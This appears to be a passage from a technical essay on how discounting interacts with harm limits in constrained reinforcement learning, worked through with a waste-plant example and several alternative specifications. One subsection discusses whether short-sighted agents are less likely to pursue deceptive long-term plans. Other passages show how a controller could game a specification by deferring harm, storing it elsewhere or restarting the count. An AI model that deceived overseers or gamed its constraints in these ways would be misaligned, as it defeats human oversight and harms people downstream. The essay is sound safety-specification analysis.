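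Both schedules in the table require a clock or a record of the remaining allowance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a remaining risk budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, but they also let the policy assign a different budget to each action. If the assigned budgets are too large on average, the method mixes in the action with the lowest estimated future cost. The guarantee applies to expected cost and depends on how accurate that estimate is. They prove that the restriction doesn't exclude the best policy when the environment is deterministic.

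Combining a discounted objective with an undiscounted requirement can also leave no optimal policy. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the agent must eventually reach a target, but its discounted cost is lower the longer it waits. The agent can always do better by taking the necessary action with a smaller probability at each step, but that probability must stay above zero for it to reach the target.

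### Are short-sighted agents safer?

Some people regard a low discount factor as a safety measure. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, an informal post by a self-described non-expert, argues that deceiving people usually takes time, because an AI system has to form a plan, give up some reward while it carries the plan out, and collect the benefit later. The post proposes a question-answering system whose reward drops to zero after a fixed date. The system would have no reason to start a plan whose benefit came after that date, and it might even reveal the plan if doing so earned reward sooner.

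An ordinary discount has a weaker version of this effect. At λ = 0.99, a plan that loses one unit now and gains nothing until 1,000 steps later is worthwhile only if it then gains more than about 23,000 units. The argument is reasonable for plans that benefit the agent only in the distant future, but a large enough gain still outweighs any discount whose weights never reach zero.

Short-sightedness also makes an agent less useful. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested an agent that knew its environment and planned by searching through simulated futures. At every step it could take a reward of 4, or forgo that reward for six steps and receive 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 in 200 steps, while with 0.6 or more it collected 33,000.

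The case for short-sighted agents concerns the reward's discount factor. It doesn't justify discounting the cost in the specification, because an agent can cause harm far in the future without planning that far ahead. A controller that optimizes only for the next hour will skip maintenance if that saves money, and the pond wall may fail a year later. A specification with λ = 0.99 an hour gives that failure almost no weight, whether the cause is a scheme, neglect or an operator's mistake. If designers want a short-sighted agent, they can give the reward a low discount factor and the cost a high one.

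### Weights that don't fall at a constant rate

As described earlier, Strotz showed that among discounts that depend only on the delay, only powers of λ prevent preferences from reversing as time passes. A common alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives an event d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where κ is positive. The weight falls quickly at first and slowly later, and psychologists use it to describe human impatience.

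For a controller that minimises harm, the reversals can be serious. Suppose κ = 1 and the harm in the pond grows by 2% an hour. Flushing k hours from now has a counted harm of 1.02ᵏ/(1 + k), which is lowest at k = 49 and k = 50, so the controller plans to flush in about 50 hours. An hour later it repeats the calculation and gets the same answer, so it never flushes. With λ = 0.99, the same controller would flush immediately, because the harm grows faster than the discount shrinks it.

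Lamont and colleagues observed this kind of procrastination. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one, so it kept taking the small reward for all 200 steps. The exact value of κ may be unreliable, because the agent reportedly became far-sighted at higher values, even though these discount delays more steeply. When the weights restart at every step, a good plan at step 0 gives a reviewer no evidence that the agent will behave well.

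Weights can fall at a declining rate without causing reversals if they depend on the date instead of the delay. Lamont and colleagues' condition for avoiding reversals is that, at any later time, the weights for all remaining dates must equal the original weights multiplied by a single positive number. They tested an agent with weights of t^−1.01, which satisfy this condition. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally pursued only the large reward, collecting 15,412 in total. It became more far-sighted with age, as Hutter's theory predicts, but it ignored the distant reward for half the run.

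There is also a good reason for declining rates. An engineer may not know the chance that the plant closes each hour. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The probability that the plant is still running at hour 1,000 is then

½ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + ½ × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45.

Using the average chance of 0.505% would give 0.006, about seventy times too little. If the plant survives for 1,000 hours, the lower chance is almost certainly the true one, so the effective discount rate falls towards that lower chance. Martin Weitzman made the corresponding argument for economics in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present ones reverses the result, though most economists in the later debate accept something like Weitzman's conclusion. The dispute doesn't affect the plant, because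 the weight in that case is the probability that the plant is still running.

Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over one common family of uncertain hazards produces exactly the hyperbolic weights. If the designer fixes these weights at step 0, the controller doesn't procrastinate, because it treats surviving so far as evidence of a low hazard. The reversals come from restarting the hyperbola at every step, which ignores that evidence.

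### Does later harm deserve less weight?

All the reasons so far concern whether a harm will happen or what an agent will do. Economists use the term "pure time preference" for treating even a harm that is certain to happen as less important because it is later. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper is a foundation of the modern theory of discounting, called this "ethically indefensible". Beard and Kaczmarek defend a version of it in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. They claim that people's position in time gives them reasons to be less concerned about the distant future, but not that present wellbeing is intrinsically better.

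One of their reasons is equality. If later generations will be richer, it may be unfair to ask poorer people today to make sacrifices for them. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that some future people will be no better off than people now, and that it is wrong to discount these people's wellbeing because their contemporaries are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries should have the main responsibility for helping them. This is plausible as a view about who should pay for aid, but less convincing as a reason to permit a plant to poison people later, since the victims' wealthy neighbours didn't cause the harm.

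Another reason to discount is special duties. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and Andreas Mogensen suggests that a generation may likewise care more about the next one than about more distant descendants. As he acknowledges, this argument depends on distance in the family tree, not on time itself. It therefore can't justify weighting a release this week differently from one six weeks later, since both would affect largely the same people.

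The least controversial reason to discount future harm is that there may be nobody left to suffer it. The economist Nicholas Stern used an assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year as his only reason for discounting future wellbeing. Parfit thought that even this risk belonged in the estimate of what will happen, not in the value of wellbeing. Beard and Kaczmarek think this disagreement is partly about terminology, but they insist that the rate should include only background risk. If an action could itself cause extinction, an assessment of it must count everything that would be lost. Likewise, an accident that the policy may cause at the plant is not a reason to discount what follows it.

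The rates in dispute are also far smaller than those common in reinforcement learning. With hourly steps, Stern's 0.1% a year corresponds to 1 − λ of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a release after 1,000 hours keeps 99.99% of its weight. At λ = 0.99 an hour, a release after one year has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. None of these arguments supports a discount that steep, so a designer who chooses it needs another reason, such as good evidence that the plant will close within days and leave no waste.

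## Specifying without discounting

A designer who can't justify a steep discount can limit harm in other ways. Seven proposals follow, each tried on the waste plant's three test runs: one tonne an hour for ever from step 230 (run 1), 1,000 tonnes at step 1,000 (run 2) and five tonnes at step 0 (run 3). As before, only runs 1 and 2 have to fail.

### A budget of zero

The simplest change is to keep the discounted sum and set B = 0. Every weight λᵗ is positive, so if costs are never negative, a single harm at any date makes the sum positive. All three test runs fail, whatever the discount factor. A limit of zero on the expected sum also works, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are zero with probability 1.

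In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this equivalence to train agents that should never enter an unsafe state. They restate the ban as an expected discounted cost of zero, which existing algorithms can handle. Many such algorithms limit how far one update can change the policy and, while the policy is still unsafe, choose the update that cuts the cost most. The agent can then get stuck. Suppose a room contains a reward and one dangerous action. The quickest way to cut the cost may be to stop entering the room, and the agent then never learns to enter it without taking that action. Wagner and colleagues require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cut, 75% in their main experiments, and use the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They prove that, in finite models, the exact version of this method converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the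 best reward available at that cost.

In Wagner and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, their method avoided any violation in at least 98% of episodes on three easier tasks, but in only 66% to 79% on four harder ones. No method they tested exceeded 93% on the harder tasks, and the safest ones mostly earned negative rewards. A policy trained under a zero budget can still violate it in a third of episodes, and they recommend additional safeguards when the system is in use. When they gave the competing methods a limit of 15 instead of 0, those methods used the extra allowance on the easier tasks and became less safe without earning much more reward.

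Numerical tolerance makes the discount matter again. If a program treats any discounted sum below 0.001 as zero, then at λ = 0.99 it accepts a single one-tonne release at step 688 or later. It also accepts a tonne an hour forever if the releases start at step 1,146, which is less than seven weeks into the plant's life.

Learning algorithms can do the same thing. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) starts from the undiscounted probability that an agent stays safe for ever. The equation for this probability generally isn't a contraction, so the paper instead uses the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, with a 1 − λ chance of stopping after each step. At λ = 0.99, a policy certain to cause harm at step 230 scores 0.901, the same as under the discounted "always". The substitution may help training, but a reviewer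 should evaluate the finished policy with the original probability.

A reviewer with a complete finite model can check a zero budget exactly without any discount. An algorithm deletes every action that could cause harm, marks the states with no actions left, deletes every action that could lead to a marked state, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A controller can avoid harm forever from any unmarked state. The calculation is fast and depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

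The disadvantage is that many useful systems can't meet a zero budget. If heavy rain can overflow the pond whatever the controller does, the algorithm marks the starting state, and the designer must decide how much harm to accept.

### An undiscounted total

The plant could have a fixed budget of ten tonnes for its whole life, with a late tonne counting as much as an early one. Under this budget, run 1 fails at step 240, when it releases its eleventh tonne. Run 2 fails at step 1,000, and run 3 passes.

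McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a strict form of this rule. Their anytime constraint requires the total cost so far to be within the budget at every step, with probability 1. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end is enough. The two checks can differ when a clean-up counts as a negative cost. For example, an operator might release 50 tonnes now and promise to remove 45 later. The final total would be five tonnes, but the anytime constraint forbids the release if the budget is below 50.

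A good policy has to keep track of the total released. If an accident may already have released ten tonnes, a controller with no record of whether this happened can't safely release any more.

Finding the best policy can be hard, because a special case of it is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items a bag can carry. Each step offers an item, with its reward as the value and its cost as the weight. McMahan and Zhu prove that the policy problem is NP-complete even with one state and two actions. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within them is NP-hard.

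These are worst cases. The difficulty comes from the number of different totals the policy might have to remember, and a plant that releases whole tonnes under a budget of ten has only eleven, from 0 to 10. When the amounts have many decimal places, McMahan and Zhu round the running total down to a coarser unit. Over 1,000 steps, a unit of 0.0001 tonnes keeps the overrun to at most 0.1 tonnes, and the policy gets at least as much reward as the best one that complies exactly. Lowering the budget to 9.9 removes the overrun, but even a change that small can greatly reduce the best achievable reward. In their knapsack tests, an exact solution for 15 steps took about a minute, while an approximation that allowed a 10% overrun handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

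Checking a fixed policy is easier. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a recursion for the highest total cost that any run can reach. From a given state, this total is the cost of the current step plus either zero or the highest total from any possible next state, whichever is larger. The zero applies when later clean-ups only lower the total.

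If a system runs forever, there may be no finite budget large enough to cover its harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) calculates the smallest budget that makes each action in each state safe to take, and this number can be infinite. It is infinite for the earlier two-state plant, which meets an expected discounted budget of ten but eventually breaks and then leaks forever. Total harm can therefore stay finite only if the system has a finite service life or can eventually stop doing harm altogether.

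The rule also excludes some policies that are acceptable on average. In an example by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the expected cost must not exceed 0.5, and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One of the resulting runs has a cost above 0.5, so an anytime budget of that size would forbid the policy.

The easiest way to game an undiscounted total is to restart the count. An operator who replaces the controller, renews the permit or divides one plant into two on paper may receive another ten-tonne allowance. The specification should therefore set the budget for the river as a whole and require that the record of past releases be kept through any change of software or owner.

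### A fresh discounted budget at every step

A designer could keep the discount but restart it at every step, as Gan and Mandal do, so that the discounted sum from each step onwards must be at most ten. Run 1 fails at step 1 because, counted from there, the releases from step 230 onwards have a discounted sum of 10.01. Run 2 fails at step 542, 458 hours before the release, and Run 3 still passes.

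The limit has to be set afresh, not merely applied again. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, impose a limit at every later step but calculate it from the original budget, because they want to prevent a different problem. A rover has to choose between two tunnels while keeping its expected cost to at most 5. The first tunnel has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would cost the rover 10 in wheel damage, and the second has no rocks. The rover's sensor then indicates rocks in the first tunnel, which raises that tunnel's expected cost to 8. The best policy under the usual limit still enters the first tunnel, because the cases in which the sensor indicates no rocks bring the average from the start down to 5.

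Ho and colleagues' rule forbids this. However, its limit at each later step is the remaining allowance, calculated from expected costs, and it grows after every harmless step. For a run without randomness, the rule is equivalent to the original budget, so runs 1 and 2 still pass. The budget in *Beyond Hard Constraints* grows in the same way. When a constraint is said to apply "at every step", a reviewer should check whether its limit grows.

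A fresh budget prevents harm from accumulating without limit in the allowance, but it permits 0.1 tonnes an hour for ever. It also permits five tonnes every 69 hours. No compliant schedule can have a higher long-run average than 0.1. If Dₜ is the discounted sum from step t, then

Dₜ = cₜ + λDₜ₊₁.

Averaging both sides over a long run shows that the average cost is (1 − λ) times the average of Dₜ, so the average cost is at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

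If the limit applies to the expected sum, a policy that causes rare disasters can also comply. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of releasing 1,000 tonnes has an expected discounted sum of exactly ten from every step. On average, it causes such a release about every 14 months.

Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, offers a way to compute compliant policies. The designer supplies a reference policy, and a new policy complies if its expected discounted cost is no higher than the reference policy's from any state. For each state, the algorithm keeps only the actions that satisfy

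immediate cost + λ × expected later cost under the reference policy ≤ the reference policy's cost from that state.

Any policy made up of these actions complies everywhere, so an ordinary algorithm can choose the one with the highest reward. The filter also removes some compliant policies, so Chang repeats the procedure, using the slack left by the latest policy. The result may still not be the best possible, and it depends heavily on the reference policy. If that policy lets a broken plant leak a tonne an hour for ever, the limit in the broken state is 100.

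### A limit per window

A sliding-window limit applies to every block of w consecutive steps. Suppose the plant may release at most ten tonnes in any 100 consecutive hours. Run 1 fails at step 240, run 2 fails at step 1,000 and run 3 passes. A window of one step limits each hour's release, and a window as long as the plant's life limits the undiscounted total.

The plant can still release 0.1 tonnes an hour for ever, or ten tonnes every 100 hours. The second schedule would violate the fresh discounted budget, because its discounted sum is 15.8. Windows are easier to explain to an operator, but their cutoff is abrupt. After releasing ten tonnes in hour 0, the plant may release another ten in hour 100 but not in hour 99.

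*Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) defines several related limits on average cost in Markov decision processes. In the strictest version, the average cost from each step onwards must fall to a threshold within a fixed number of steps. With a threshold of 0.1 and 100 steps, this version gives the same verdicts on the test runs as above. Other versions are much weaker. If the designer doesn't fix the number of steps in advance, run 2 passes, because 1,000 tonnes average out to 0.1 after 10,000 hours. Run 2 also passes if the requirement only has to hold from some point onwards.

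A window limit can remove the incentive to bunch harm together. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026) prove this for a large class of limits in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*. They assume that the set of permitted windows is convex, so mixing two permitted windows gives another, and that a permitted window stays permitted when its first action is moved to the end. A limit on the total release has both properties. If the reward is also known and undiscounted, with no increasing returns, repeating a single permitted action is optimal whenever the window length w divides the length of the run. For other lengths, it falls short of the optimum by an amount at most proportional to w. A controller with a discounted reward could still gain by releasing its ten tonnes early in each window.

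Learning under such a limit can be harder than planning, because the learner's experiments must also obey the limit. If a rule required all actions in a window to be identical, a learner could never change its first choice, even if it was bad. Hosseini and colleagues' bound on lost reward therefore includes the number of steps needed to switch from repeating one action to repeating another. They tested their methods on recommending varied content and on choosing between language models under a cost limit, and report no violations in any window.

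The main computational demand is memory, because the controller generally has to store the last w − 1 actions. With releases of zero or one tonne, a window of 100 hours and a limit of ten tonnes, there are about 17.5 trillion permitted histories. Fixed blocks need much less memory. A controller that releases at most five tonnes in each successive block of 100 hours stays within ten in any 100 consecutive hours, since these can overlap only two blocks. It has to store only its position in the block and the tonnes released so far in that block, which have 600 possible combinations. The drawback is that its long-run average release can be at most 0.05 tonnes an hour.

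### The long-run average

The long-run average is the limit of the total cost divided by the number of steps. If a specification limits this average to at most 0.1, run 1 fails because its average is 1. Runs 2 and 3 pass because their averages are 0, as is the average of any run with a finite total cost. A run with an infinite total cost can also pass if the harm becomes rare enough.

The average is easy to calculate for a known model. *Generalized maximum entropy estimation* (2017) formulates the search for a policy with a limit on its expected average cost as a linear program. In a finite model, this is an ordinary linear program, like those that solve discounted problems.

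However, Boker and Hefetz (2025), in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, note that inclusion is undecidable for nondeterministic automata whose values are long-run averages, citing a result from 2010. Universality is also undecidable for them, so no algorithm can tell for every such model whether, whatever the weather, some way of running the plant would keep the average within the limit. With a single discount factor the question is at worst open, so replacing the discounted sum with an average makes this check harder. The corresponding two-player games are still decidable.

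An average limit is a useful supplement for systems with no planned end, where some harm is unavoidable. It should never be the only limit, because no finite log can prove that a plant has violated it.

### A finite horizon and a condition on the final state

Many systems have a planned end, so the designer can add up all harm until then without a discount. Suppose the horizon covers steps 0 to 999 and the budget is ten tonnes. Run 1 fails and run 3 passes. Run 2 also passes, because it releases nothing until step 1,000, just after the horizon ends. Extending the horizon by one step would include this release but not one at step 1,001.

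A specification can address the problem directly by limiting the final state. If the pond may contain at most ten tonnes at the end, a controller that stores 1,000 tonnes there fails.

Engineers use such conditions in model predictive control, where the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Without a final condition, a controller that looks 1,000 hours ahead could make a plan every hour that leaves the pond full at the end. Each new plan would end an hour later than the last, so the controller would never have to deal with the waste.

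Designers usually require the plan to end in an invariant set, a set of states where some control rule can keep the system forever while respecting the limits. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) explains why this works in a deterministic system. After carrying out the first step of a valid plan, the controller can keep the rest and add one more step inside the set, so it always has a valid plan. *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes that the argument extends to random disturbances of limited size if the system can stay in the set despite them.

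If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, this guarantee generally fails. The methods in both papers then recalculate the limit at each step so that a valid plan still exists. This keeps the controller running, but a reviewer should record how the limit changes and how much harm it permits over the whole run.

A policy can game the final condition by storing harm in something the condition doesn't mention. For example, a pond may be empty while its wall is cracked, its pumps are worn out and its sludge has moved to a neighbouring field. The list of harm stores from the deferral test is therefore a good starting point for writing the condition. Finding an invariant set can also be hard, for the same reason that engineers seldom know the exact set of viable states.

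### Dose limits for a million years

Regulators have used a long horizon without discounting. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, limits the radiation dose to a hypothetical person who lives nearby and drinks the local groundwater. The rule, 40 CFR Part 197, sets the limit at 15 millirems a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal and 100 millirems a year after that, up to one million years.

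The agency's original 2001 rule covered only the first 10,000 years. It had a finite horizon and no final condition, so a repository whose containers failed shortly afterwards would have complied, whatever they released. The US National Academy of Sciences had recommended assessing the repository at the time of greatest risk, which could come much later. A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off in 2004 because Congress had required the standard to follow the Academy's advice. The agency added the later limit in 2008.

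Under the revised rule, the dose limit rises by a factor of 6.7 after year 10,000 and doesn't rise again. A discount of only 0.1% a year would give a dose in year 10,000 a weight of about 0.000045, and the weight would keep falling for the next 990,000 years. The standard limits the dose in each year, so it doesn't restrict the total dose over many generations. Compliance depends on the average of the projected doses, so some projections may exceed the limit. The separate limits on groundwater contamination still end at 10,000 years.

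### Criteria from economics

Economists have long looked for ways to compare endless sequences without discounting. The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, compares running totals. Applied to harm, it ranks one run above another if the first run's total is lower from some step onwards. It ranks run 3 above run 2, because run 3's total is lower from step 1,000 on, and run 2 above run 1, whose total passes 1,000 tonnes at step 1,230. The criterion therefore puts the three runs in the order of their actual harm.

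To turn this ranking into a specification, the designer has to choose a reference run that the system must match or beat. If the reference is run 3, both other runs fail. If the reference is a steady release of 0.1 tonnes an hour, run 2 passes, because the reference also reaches 1,000 tonnes after 10,000 hours. A plant that has fallen behind a steady reference could always catch up later, so no one can prove a violation from a finite log.

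Some runs are also impossible to rank. Suppose one plant releases 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … tonnes and another releases 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … tonnes. The first plant's running total alternates forever between one tonne higher and one tonne lower than the second's.

No formula can fix this defect entirely. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no rule can assign a number to every endless sequence, give the same number when two dates swap their values, and always give a better number when one date improves and none gets worse. The undiscounted total treats all dates alike but can't rank two endless leaks. Discounting makes it possible to rank them, but it gives later dates less weight.

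Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise in *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996). She calls a criterion a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one sequence above another, changes beyond some date can't reverse the ranking. Discounted sums of bounded costs are dictatorships of the present. A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if changes to any finite beginning can't reverse its rankings, as with the long-run average. Chichilnisky requires a criterion to be neither. Given her other conditions, it must be the sum of two parts, one that weights individual dates and one that depends only on what happens in the limit.

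For the plant, such a rule could be

discounted sum + 100 × long-run average ≤ 10.

Run 1 has a value of about 110 and fails. But run 2 has a value of 0.043 and passes, because a single release at step 1,000 is too late to matter in the first part and too brief to matter in the second. Chichilnisky's conditions protect the present and the endless future, but not any particular date in between, so they are inadequate for catastrophes that happen once.

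Such a sum can leave no best policy, as can some of the objectives described earlier. If the objective adds the discounted expense of treatment to long-run average harm, starting treatment an hour later always saves money without changing the average, so no starting time is best.

### Comparing and combining the proposals

The table uses the limits from the examples above. "Fresh budget" means a discounted budget of ten tonnes from every step at λ = 0.99.

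| Proposal | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Example of harm that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of zero | Fails | Fails | Fails | None, if the arithmetic is exact |
| Undiscounted total of 10 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Ten tonnes in any one hour |
| Fresh budget | Fails | Fails | Passes | 0.1 tonnes an hour for ever |
| At most 10 in any 100 hours | Fails | Fails | Passes | Ten tonnes every 100 hours for ever |
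| Long-run average of 0.1 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Any finite total |
| Total of 10 over 1,000 hours, pond nearly empty at the end | Fails | Fails if the waste is in the pond | Passes | Harm stored outside the pond |
| Overtaking, with run 3 as the reference | Fails | Fails | Passes | Five tonnes in any one hour |
| Chichilnisky's rule | Fails | Passes | Passes | Any single release that comes late enough |

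Different kinds of harm need different limits. A zero budget is right for events that are never acceptable, such as a collapse of the pond wall. A pollutant that stays in the river needs a limit on its undiscounted total, because its effect depends on how much has accumulated. If the river recovers between releases, a limit over a window about as long as the recovery time is more suitable. Any system that can store harm also needs a final condition, whichever other limits apply.

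For a plant with a life of 20 years, a reasonable combination might be:

- the pond wall never collapses;
- the plant releases at most five tonnes in each successive block of 100 hours;
- it releases at most 1,000 tonnes over its whole life;
- at closure, the pond is nearly empty and the equipment passes an inspection.

The second and third limits are both needed, because the plant could release 8,760 tonnes over the 20 years without the third and all 1,000 tonnes in one hour without the second. The three test runs are still useful, since run 1 exceeds the block limit at step 235, run 2 exceeds it at step 1,000, and run 3 just complies.

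Limits can be impossible to satisfy together, so the designer should check this before training. If releases are in whole tonnes, two counters and a clock turn the limits into a ban on certain states, and the designer can then use the marking algorithm for zero budgets to check whether a controller can always comply. The block and lifetime counters multiply the number of plant states by about 600,000, and the clock for the closure date increases it further. The total is large but often manageable, and coarser units reduce it.

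The discount can stay in the reward, where it helps with learning, and a shield can enforce the undiscounted limits while the system runs. A shield is a program that overrides an agent's action when that action would break a rule. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) builds shields for policies already trained on discounted or average rewards. Building these shields requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or how the policy works. The paper describes the least restrictive shields as tractable for pure safety rules, and it extends the method to requirements that something good eventually happens, such as a clean-up after every spill.

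For these eventual requirements, a setting controls how strongly the shield pushes the agent. Anand and colleagues prove that a weak enough push keeps the expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum, if the agent can get from any part of the permitted region to any other. A weak push can also cause a long wait, so a clean-up requirement should include a deadline in hours.
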